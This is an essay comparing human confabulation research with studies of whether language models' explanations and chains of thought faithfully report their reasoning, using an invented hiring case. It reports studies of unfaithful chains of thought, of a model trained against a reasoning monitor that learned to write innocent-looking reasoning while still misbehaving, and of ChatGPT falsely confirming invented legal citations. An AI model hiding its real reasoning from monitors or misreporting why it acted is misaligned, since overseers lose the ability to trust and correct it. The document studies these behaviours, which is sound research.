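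Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, coins the word "exoplanation" for a statement that looks like an explanation of a model's output but cannot be grounded in the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar argues that a model explaining an earlier answer cannot report on the parameters, training data or activations behind that answer because it has no access to them. Asking for the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't make the explanation any better grounded. Choi started from much the same facts and concluded that models explain themselves about as well as people do. Sarkar's "cannot" is probably too strong, since the self-blinding study cites other experiments in which models accurately reported some facts about their internal states.

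Sarkar's main example of harm is a brief filed by New York lawyers that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. The example does not fit exactly, because the lawyers were asking about a fact and not about why the model had given its earlier answer. But it shows how easily a confident second answer can make people trust a false first one.

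Sarkar wants systems that are asked for an explanation to say that they can't explain their own behaviour, and then to give arguments for and against the answer, which the user could still use to assess it. Such a warning carries risks, however. Peters fears that telling people about the missing self-regulation could reduce their trust in accurate systems, and Barez and colleagues worry that developers might use the known unreliability of explanations to disclaim responsibility for them.

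Sarkar also concedes to the equal-standard view that an explanation can be useful without describing a mechanism. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and would gain little from an account of how the network produced it.

Barez and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They don't demand a full account of the mechanism either. Each step has to matter, so a step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion also has to depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning must not omit anything critical. They list sound logic too, but say it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. Both explanations in the hiring case omit the order of the files,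 so neither is faithful.

Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning. It classified 21.7% as having a method or a safety argument that depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. This figure may well be too high, because GPT-4o had included ten of a random hundred papers that a person, classifying them independently, had not. The researchers checked the figures for high-stakes fields more thoroughly and found this reliance in 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance, but these samples are small. If specialists rely on chains of thought this often, ordinary users probably do too, but the survey didn't count how many people the explanations had misled.

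Barez and colleagues acknowledge asking more of models than we ask of people. Besides privacy, they give two reasons. First, in critical jobs, other people can check what someone says against documents and licences, whereas many researchers use chains of thought without any such check. Second, people don't normally receive training that separates what they think from what they say, but developers can train a model this way, even by accident. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor's assessment of its chain of thought. The model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

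The first reason depends on how people currently use models, and would no longer apply if they started checking the reasoning. The second is more serious. People also learn to hide what they think, but a developer can produce the same concealment in every copy of a model with one round of training, and may not realise it has happened.

People can mislead on a large scale too. Nearly all of the manager's forty colleagues were ready to give a false reason for their choice, and if hiring managers elsewhere do the same, together they could misinform an enormous number of applicants, without any one manager reaching them all. One faulty model could repeat the same mistake in a thousand firms, but Hill counts uniformity among the things that make *human* opacity safer, and a single correction could fix a shared mistake. The firms would still have to discover the mistake first, which is a good reason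 to test a widely used model more carefully than one manager. The same concern about reach would justify stricter rules for a national newspaper or a government department.

The number of people an explanation reaches doesn't affect whether anyone deliberated. Suppose one firm asks the model about A and B on Monday, the model recommends B, and ten thousand other firms start using it on Tuesday. Its explanations can now mislead far more people, but whatever led it to recommend B had already happened.

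## Doubting that either deliberates, and judging deliberation by conduct instead

Those who dispute how much to ask of machines assume that people deliberate at least some of the time. A sceptic doubts even that, because accounts like the manager's of why she chose B are often false, and if hers is, the weighing she remembers may have played no part in her choice. Defenders of the conduct-based view accept the same findings but think that how the manager responds to reasons matters more than how well she describes her own mind.

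The sceptic can draw in particular on Daniel Wegner, Nick Chater and Peter Carruthers. All three write mainly about self-knowledge or the feeling of will, so their arguments need a further premise to show that deliberation is an illusion.

### The feeling of having decided

In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argue that the feeling of having willed an action is an inference. People get the feeling when a thought comes shortly before an action and fits it, and the action has no other obvious cause. If a tree branch kept moving on a windless day just after someone thought it was about to, that person would start to feel responsible for the movement. Wegner and Wheatley think we come to feel responsible for moving our own arms and legs in much the same way.

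In an experiment designed to show that people can feel they caused an action when they didn't, each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate posing as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a board fixed to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty small objects, such as a swan and a car. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music as a signal to stop somewhere, then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0%) to "I intended to make the stop" (100%). On four trials, the confederate secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The student heard that object's name through headphones 30, five or one seconds before the stop, or one second after it.

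The students rated the forced stops at 52% on average, close to the 56% they gave to stops they had been free to make. Ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or just after. The data are limited because the confederate could not always force the stop, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four trials. Even 56% is only a middling rating for a stop that the students really did make. Sharing a mouse with a stranger probably left them unsure who was doing what, whereas the manager chose B alone at her desk.

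Even if the result is sound, it shows only that people can feel they intended something they did not do. Wegner and Wheatley go much further and call it an error to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions. They reason that an unconscious process could produce both the thought and the action, so that the thought precedes the action without causing it. Yet they also allow that thoughts may have deep causal connections to actions, and that the apparent cause is probably the real one some of the time.

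In the hiring case, the order of the files is a hidden cause of this kind, and it could have worked in two ways. Reading B's file first might have made the manager prefer B and, separately, put B's experience in her mind, in which case her thought about experience would have had no effect on her choice. Or it might have led her to judge A by experience, and A then fell short. Either way, she would have chosen A if the files had been in the opposite order, so she fails the reasons test. But in the second case she did weigh reasons, and that weighing helped settle her choice, even though the order of the files had biased it.

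The firm varied only the reading order, so the results from the forty colleagues don't show which of these happened. To find out, it would also have to vary the experience listed in the files. If managers who read B first still prefer B when B's file lists no more experience than A's, thinking about experience probably made little difference. The sceptic's case depends on that being the usual result.

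In *When consciousness matters*, the philosopher Nahmias (2002) reviews Wegner's later book on the subject and explains that its thesis requires the brain system that produces the experience of willing to receive information about our actions without influencing them. Wegner's evidence consists largely of odd cases, such as hypnosis and Ouija boards, in which the feeling of willing occurs without the action or the action without the feeling. Nahmias replies that a thought may cause an action on some occasions even if it does not on others.

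His other objection, which matters more for deliberation, is that Wegner concentrates on thoughts that come moments before a movement, although much conscious thinking happens earlier. Someone decides to drive home, or to propose marriage, and leaves most of the movements to habit. An athlete trains so that she won't have to think about each move during a match. Other critics also think Wegner overreaches. Zhu (2004), in *Is conscious will an illusion?*, finds unwarranted leaps in his argument. Ainslie (2004), in *The self is virtual, the will is not illusory*, accepts that our sense of owning our actions may be an illusion but denies that the will is one.

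Nahmias says it would be a miracle if the brain's planning had no effect on its production of movement. That is a reasonable judgement of plausibility, but it doesn't prove that earlier planning causes anything. To use Wegner's argument against deliberation, a sceptic would need evidence that comparisons people make minutes or days in advance don't affect what they do. The longest interval in the cursor experiment was 30 seconds, and Libet's recordings, which Wegner also relies on, involve even shorter ones.

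### Reasons made up on request

The behavioural scientist Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, attacks self-knowledge more directly. People in choice-blindness experiments explain a choice they never made as confidently as one they did make, and he infers that neither explanation comes from looking inward. On his account, the manager had no stable belief that experience matters most, and she made up that reason when the director asked for one.

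The last part of this is hard to accept as it stands. An article in Nautilus points out that a person who isn't thinking about eggplants still knows that an eggplant is a food, and can recall this when it's relevant. That looks very much like a stored belief. The manager presumably knew all week what the job involved, even while she was asleep.

Even if Chater is right, improvised reasons undermine deliberation only if they come too late to affect the choice. The manager may have had no view about how to weigh three extra years of experience against a better degree until she had both files open. If she formed one on the spot and chose B because of it, she was both improvising and deliberating. Many ordinary decisions must be like this, since nobody has a ready-made ranking of every pair of job applicants.

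Deliberation is an illusion only if people improvise their reasons after choosing, or if the reasons they improvise beforehand don't affect the choice. Asking people to explain a choice they have already made can't establish either claim. Chater himself ends with the idea that people should see themselves as creating who they are, which would be odd advice if nothing they came up with could affect what they did.

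The model improvises too, since it has no stored view of A and B from last week and composes its page from scratch. But it writes the page before it makes the recommendation, so Chater's argument gives no special reason to think the page comes too late to influence the recommendation.

### Decisions that nobody is aware of

In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Carruthers (2009) argues that we learn about our own attitudes with the same ability we use to work out what other people think. He told Scientific American that judgments, decisions and intentions never become conscious. In his view, we are conscious only of sensory things, such as mental images and the words we hear in our heads, and we interpret these to find out what we think.

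When the manager hears herself think "B, then", she has to infer from that sentence that she has decided, much as the director does when he hears her say it aloud. She has more evidence than he does, because he can't hear her inner speech, but she can still misread it. Confabulation would then be unsurprising, since people often misread each other.

On OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, Carruthers calls our sense of conscious self-control an illusion, because unconscious beliefs, goals and decisions "pull the strings in the background". This account makes decisions unconscious but doesn't eliminate them, and the beliefs and goals behind them are still the manager's own. If her unconscious belief that the job needs experience combines with her goal of filling it well, and B wins as a result, she has weighed reasons without being aware of it.

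Carruthers's view would make deliberation an illusion only if deliberation had to include a *conscious* decision. Some people may want to define it that way, but a person can weigh reasons, and the weighing can help settle what they do, without a conscious decision. Carruthers may also be wrong about conscious decisions. Shepherd (2013), in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers fails to establish that people never make them. The answer depends partly on what deciding is. On the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, a person decides by assenting to a plan, which is different from saying "I'll do it" in inner speech. If people can be conscious of assenting, showing that inner speech is not a decision doesn't establish that people never decide consciously.

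A language model can be compared to a person as Carruthers describes one, with the written text as inner speech and the activations as the hidden part. Anyone who accepts his view of people can't dismiss the model just because whatever settles its answer is hidden. But Carruthers assumes that there are beliefs and goals behind a person's inner speech. Whether a network contains anything similar, and whether it weighs anything, is the open question about machine deliberation.

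### Working out reasons in company

The philosopher John Doris gives a better argument for scepticism in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), though he ends up rejecting it. He uses the term *defeaters* for causes of behaviour that people would not accept as reasons if they knew about them. The order of the files is an example, since the manager would be embarrassed to learn that it had determined the choice. Doris argues that when a defeater causes someone's behaviour, that person has not exercised agency in what they did. Because psychologists keep finding defeaters, we can rarely be confident that none was involved on a given occasion.

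This argument doesn't assume that conscious thought has no effect, and its conclusion is more modest. It concludes that we usually can't tell whether a person exercised agency. The same worry applies to the model, although the firm can at least check for the defeaters it thinks of by rerunning the model.

Doris responds by giving up the assumption that agency depends on accurate reflection about oneself. On his account, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, which show in what they do and defend over a long period. They work out those values largely with other people, by giving reasons, hearing objections and revising what they said. The reasons can be useful even when they are inaccurate accounts of why someone acted. Once the manager has told her colleagues that experience matters, they can hold her to it, which is close to Peters's point about living up to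 one's reasons. People can therefore exercise agency even if ignorance of oneself is widespread.

But Doris is writing about agency and moral responsibility, and a person can express her values without weighing anything, as a driver does when she brakes for a child. His account supports a claim about *deliberation* only if some of the weighing happens in conversation while the decision is still open. Suppose the director questions the manager before the offer goes out, a colleague points out that the manager turned down someone with more experience than B last month, and the manager reopens A's file. The three of them are now weighing reasons together. If the conversation changes the manager's mind, or gives her a reason to stick with B that she would otherwise have lacked, it helps settle who gets the job, whatever caused her first preference. If she has already signed the contract, the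 same conversation can only affect the next appointment.

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves and persuade others. This would explain why someone working alone finds reasons for whatever she already favours and stops at the first one that sounds good enough. People might reason better together because they are more demanding about others' arguments, particularly when they disagree. Mercier and Sperber cite a well-known four-card logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone but that groups usually solve by discussing it.

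A sceptic could take this as support, since a faculty for justifying ourselves sounds like a faculty for making excuses. But listeners can reject excuses, and those who change their minds for good arguments are responding to reasons. The evolutionary part is also difficult to test, but the conduct-based view requires only that people often judge other people's arguments better than their own.

For the firm, this suggests having two managers read the files in opposite orders and then argue about the candidates until they agree. One will probably press A's qualifications and the other B's experience. If both read B first, arguing won't help much, because they will mostly give each other more reasons for B. Two copies of the model could argue in the same way, but if they share a bias that file order doesn't expose, their agreement means as little as that of two managers who started on the same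 side.

### A good reason and the reason that moved someone

Whether an appointment was good is a separate question from whether the manager deliberated about it, and a distinction from the philosophy of action helps to separate them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish a *motivating reason*, which is what moved someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which actually counts in favour of the action. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it. This motivating reason makes sense of what he does, but he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk, so on balance he had better reason not to donate.

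A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. B's experience is a normative reason for hiring B even if it influenced neither the manager nor the model. Babic and colleagues draw an analogy with an appeal judge, who examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out what moved her. The trial judge may have been too friendly to the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but the appeal is about whether her stated reasons are sound. They make an exception for extreme cases such as bribery. They think people affected by automated decisions, including hiring decisions, should likewise get a justification. It can be written after the decision because it isn't meant to report what caused it. They think people should write it, since working out what is right should not be left to a machine.

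On this approach the firm could justify hiring B by her experience, whether a person or a machine chose her. But one of Babic and colleagues' own examples shows why that may not be enough. To show that understanding an algorithm can reduce our trust in it, they imagine one for allocating donated organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. A patient near the top of the list might well deserve the place, but the rule about cars would still be indefensible. Choosing by file order is the same sort of rule. Babic and colleagues allow a justification to concern the outcome, the process or both, and the manager and the model could justify only the outcome.

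Babic and colleagues write that machines are "only useful or not useful" and have no readily discernible motivations, but they aren't trying to say when a machine deliberates. Following Derek Parfit, they note that a normative reason becomes a motivating one when a person acts for it. A defender of the conduct-based view can't leave motivating reasons out, because an agent that never acted on the considerations in favour of an option would not be deliberating, however easily other people could justify its choices. The defender therefore needs a way to find out whether an agent acts on good reasons, and can't rely on asking the agent.

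### Cross-examination

Chater, who doubts that anyone can introspect, has helped propose a way to judge AI systems by their conduct. In Warwick Business School's *Black box*, he and the mathematician Simon Myers note that people get along without inspecting each other's brains. We ask for reasons, challenge them and notice contradictions. Chater and Myers suggest treating an AI system the same way, both before its release and for as long as people use it. A user would ask the system to justify what it says and does, ask what it would say if an assumption changed, compare its answers to related questions, watch whether it stays coherent over a long exchange, and confront it with contradictions.

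They concede that the human case is easier, because people share a kind of mind and a history, which lets them make reasonable guesses about each other. They also warn that a capable system or a person might pass every check and still be unreliable or deceptive.

Questioning alone would probably miss the problem in the hiring case. The director could ask the manager whether experience matters in this job, whether she would say the same next week and why A's qualifications count for less. Neither she nor the model would need information about the order effect to answer sensibly. Consistency is also weak evidence, since models stay consistent with choices that came from a random draw.

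Asking an agent what it would decide if the facts were different is also unreliable, because the self-blinding experiments showed that models are bad at predicting what they would decide without a given fact. The tester should instead change the facts and ask for a new decision. She could give the model a version of A's file with B's years of experience and see whether it now prefers A. To test the manager, she would need a new pair of similar applicants, or other managers, so the result would be less certain.

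With that change, cross-examination starts to distinguish agents that respond to reasons from agents that only talk about them. A manager is responding to reasons, even if she describes her thinking badly, when she prefers the more experienced applicant regardless of whom she sees first and drops that preference on learning that the applicant lacks a required qualification. On the conduct-based view, this is good evidence that she deliberates, and the same behavior in a model is evidence of the same kind.

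### When good conduct comes too cheaply

The formula that scores applicants by points would do very well on these tests. Its result doesn't depend on which file is on top, it ranks A first as soon as A has enough extra experience, and it gives the same result every time. If consistent responses to the relevant facts are sufficient, the formula deliberates better than the manager. Few people would accept that, and a critic can fairly object that the conduct-based view counts any system with well-ordered outputs as deliberating.

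A defender can reply that the formula responds to facts but not to arguments. If the director objects that it counts the same two years of training twice, once as a qualification and once as experience, someone has to rewrite the formula before it can take this into account. The manager can consider the objection herself, and she can also see that it applies to last month's applicants or explain why it doesn't matter here. Deliberation in the ordinary sense includes reconsidering what should count as a reason, and how much, when someone raises a point that nobody had prepared for.

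This excludes the formula, but the critic can propose a machine that it would not exclude. The philosopher Ned Block imagined one that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next line. It could answer any objection within that length as well as a thoughtful person could, without weighing anything, yet it would count as deliberating if deliberation were only conduct.

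The best answer is to treat conduct as evidence of deliberation rather than as deliberation itself. When the manager handles a new objection well, the most likely explanation is that something in her compared the reasons and the comparison affected her choice. We know of a different explanation for the good conduct of Block's machine, so its conduct isn't evidence that it deliberates. There are far too many possible conversations of ordinary length for anyone to build such a machine for them, so the example doesn't undermine the evidence we get from real agents.

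This answer means that a discovery about what goes on inside an agent could overturn a verdict based on conduct. That makes the conduct-based view less attractive, since part of its appeal was that it seemed to avoid questions about the inside. The view still need not require an agent to pass the reasons, recognition and weighing tests on every choice, but it keeps the central idea of the weighing test, that the weighing must affect what the agent does.

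Judging deliberation by conduct also requires more care with language models than with people. Developers train models on enormous amounts of human argument, so a model might give a fitting reply to an objection because such replies usually follow such objections, even if the objection has no bearing on its choice. This possibility is much less far-fetched than Block's machine. It doesn't show that models never weigh reasons, since a network might need to do something like weighing to predict arguments well. But a good reply from a model is weaker evidence of deliberation than one from the manager, so testers should also look at whether the model's choice changes.

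A change of choice can also mislead, because models often give in to whoever is talking to them. To control for this, a tester could raise two objections in equally firm language in separate conversations, one that B's experience was in a different trade and the other that A's file is printed on better paper. If the model reconsiders B only after the objection about the trade, the content of the objection made a difference. If it abandons B just as readily over the paper, it is yielding to pressure, and its willingness to revise is not evidence of deliberation. The director could run the same test on the manager, who may also be inclined to agree with her boss.

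## Whether people and models know why they chose

The manager and the model in the hiring case both failed the reasons test, but they are invented. How far the case applies to real people and models depends on how often they get the cause of a choice wrong and which kinds of cause they miss.

### Stockings, detergents and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes two studies they ran in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. They asked 378 passers-by which of four different nightgowns was the best quality, and asked 52 others the same about four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured whatever lay on the right, and chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked why they had made their choice. Virtually everyone denied that position might have affected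 it when asked directly, usually with a worried glance.

The researchers found the effect of position by accident, after failing to sway people by changing how the clothes smelled. Position does not always affect choices in the same way. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments in which people preferred the middle option, for instance among chairs, pens or packets of chewing gum.

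In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

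People also name causes that had no effect. Students watched a short documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. So asking people directly about a suspected cause doesn't reliably show whether it mattered, because many will agree either way.

In the study closest to the hiring case, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced them. The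 correlation between their reports and the true effects was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence and −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

A separate group, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. Their answers matched the readers' reports closely, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99, and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying common theories about what influences people. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may be relying only on her idea of why people enjoy parties. They therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is *more* accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

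### Knowing what one thinks and knowing what caused it

Nisbett and Wilson accept that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans, usually better than anyone watching her. They call this knowledge of *content* and contrast it with knowledge of *process*, meaning how one mental state led to another. An acquaintance of theirs, asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right about what went through his mind, but he hadn't explained how he remembered his uncle's name.

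The manager likewise knows that she prefers B and that she thinks experience matters. She can know both without knowing whether the belief caused the preference.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about the stocking experiment, uses a related distinction to defend introspection. It argues that sceptics have confused the decision process with its causes. The position of the stockings was one of those causes, so a shopper who failed to report it did not necessarily misperceive her own decision process. This is a fair defence, but it won't help the manager pass the reasons test. The director wants to know what made the difference between A and B, and an accurate account of the manager's thoughts could still leave that out.

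### Split-brain patients and moral dumbfounding

Some of the most vivid cases of confabulation come from patients who had the bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. Each half sees mainly the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., a chicken's claw on his right and a snowy scene on his left, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he saw. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. The shovel matched the snow, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. When asked about the shovel, he said without hesitation that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

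Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever a person does, and that it works the same way in healthy people. The experiment is unusually clear about the true cause of the choice, but the claim about healthy people needs other evidence, because the half of P.S.'s brain that answered had no access to the snow. The case shows how readily someone can invent a reason when they have no access to the real one, but not how often healthy people lack that access.

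In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues looked for a similar failure in moral judgement. They interviewed 30 students about stories such as that of Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use contraception, tell nobody and come to no harm. Many students called this wrong and cited the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these, some students gave up their reasons one by one but kept the verdict. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*. He inferred that an intuition had produced the verdict and that the reasons came afterwards.

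Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this in 2015. They found that many participants didn't believe that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone who expects harm has an ordinary reason to object, which may be the one she gave at the start. If the interviewer rules that reason out, that doesn't show it played no part in her judgment. Once Royzman and colleagues accounted for these doubts, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Later experiments by Cillian McHugh and colleagues found some dumbfounded participants, so the dispute is now partly about how common they are.

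Even on Haidt's reading, dumbfounding is an odd example of confabulation, because a student who says "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong" has stopped offering false reasons. She may lack a justification, but she is more candid than the shopper who cited the weave to explain a choice between identical stockings.

### Problems with the early evidence

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller published the best-known reply to the 1977 paper a year later. They objected that it never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of its studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. The original correlations were also unreliable, because each compared average reports with average effects for only five facts. A correlation of −0.31 could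 easily be chance with so few points.

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective and that participants might have been answering as they thought the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had acknowledged a similar possibility, since a shopper might deny being influenced by an item's position to avoid looking silly. They also admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

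Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what passes through short-term memory, and that these reports are most reliable when people think aloud during a task. If a researcher later asks about a cause they never paid attention to, they can only infer an answer. A shopper who compares the fabric of the stockings pays no attention to their position, so she has no memory of it to report.

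Ben Newell and David Shanks, reviewing the evidence in 2014, questioned whether the shoppers' answers were wrong. If a shopper looked along the table from left to right and adopted each new pair as her favourite when it seemed no worse than her current one, she would end up choosing a pair on the right. She would be comparing the pairs on quality, and position would matter only because it determined which pair she looked at last. "Quality" would then be a true but incomplete answer. The manager's answer would be incomplete in the same way if reading B's file first led her to judge A by experience, though she would still fail the reasons test.

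### When people are accurate

These objections show that the early experiments can't establish that people are generally ignorant of why they choose, but they reveal less about how accurate people are. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) measured that accuracy directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. In two studies, participants chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In the third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

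Each participant made 100 choices between two options. A table described both options by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers worked out the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights they had reported.

The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which made their task easy. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of several shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

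Morris and colleagues also applied the outsider criterion. They showed a second group the choices that earlier participants had made and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The outsiders' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore knew something that couldn't be inferred from their choices. Introspection is the obvious explanation, though they may instead have drawn on memories of past choices or theories about themselves. The choosers' accuracy surprised specialists. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher.

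The conditions were favourable, because the tables laid out the attributes explicitly and the researchers told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. More importantly, participants had to report only on attributes in the table. The researchers randomised which home came first but didn't ask anyone whether that had affected them. The results on homes and stockings are compatible, because someone can know that she cares twice as much about size as about the kitchen without knowing that she slightly favours whichever home she sees first.

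The evidence suggests that people explain their choices most accurately when they attended to the cause, would recognise it as a reason, and are asked soon afterwards. Explicit rules also help. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to know roughly how they weigh an application, because they learn rules for it and get feedback, although they counted this as knowledge of the rules. People are least accurate about causes that seem too silly to matter, such as order and position. A manager choosing between applicants could therefore report accurately how much she values experience but be quite unreliable about whether the order of the files affected her.

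### Hints that a model follows and doesn't mention

Researchers test models in much the same way as they tested shoppers. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the hint appears in the model's explanation as a reason for its answer.

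In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied widely from task to task. Both studies tested models that predate reasoning models.

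*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, repeated the hint test on reasoning models. It used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message presented as the result of unauthorised access to the system. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned using it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The rate varied by hint, and for the message about unauthorised access it was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

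The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded a model for correct answers on hard problems at first made its reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Both models date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the percentages may not apply to current models. It is unclear whether newer training would raise them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, who helped build Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts that the usual training gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. Quanta Magazine also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer publish the raw chains of thought. An outside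 researcher who runs the hint test on one of these companies' models may therefore be scoring a summary, which could omit an admission in the original.

### How a model adds two numbers

Sometimes researchers can compare a model's explanation with the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

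This looks like what Nisbett and Wilson found in people. The model gave the standard theory of how addition works, which must appear many thousands of times in its training text, instead of describing what the network had just done. But its error was about its own mechanism. People can't describe their own mechanisms either, and the reasons test doesn't require such a description.

The tracing method also has limits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) worry mainly that researchers draw the diagram from a substitute network, trained to imitate the original in a more readable form. But researchers can check the diagram by intervening on the original. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram included a step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced that step with one for California,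 the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

A newer technique, the *natural language autoencoder*, translates activations directly into English. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Researchers have applied this to several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. In one test, a model ignored the result from a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that it was relying on the stored answer, and a separate method confirmed this.

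Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Similarly, someone could correctly identify B as "the candidate with more experience" without showing that experience got her the job. In the rigged-tool case, the separate method supplied the missing evidence. A description read from the network therefore has to pass the reasons test, just as the manager's explanation does.

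### What models can report

Models do better on a task like the one with rental homes. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models on example decisions that followed random weights for each option's attributes. They measured how far each model had absorbed the weights, then asked it how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The models could report the weights accurately, although the training had shown them only decisions. Further training in describing their own decisions improved their reports, including those on weights the researchers had not instilled.

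This matches the human result well and has a similar gap, since the attributes were ones that anyone would offer as reasons. A model that can report how much weight it gives experience might still fail to report a preference for whichever file comes first.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to explain their decisions by editing the input until the decision changed. For example, a model that had classified a film review as positive had to edit the review as little as possible so that it would classify the new version as negative. The researchers then gave the model the edited review to see whether it did. The models came from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and ranged from about one billion to over 70 billion parameters. Larger models succeeded much more often, with the success rate rising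 by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

A model's ability to edit a text so that its own answer changes is only weak evidence of self-knowledge. Almost any reader could turn a positive review negative by changing "wonderful" to "dreadful", so by the outsider criterion the model's edits would have to work better than someone else's. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits agreed better with passages that people had marked as important but changed the models' own answers less often, so asking for a rationale made the explanations look more sensible but describe the models less well.

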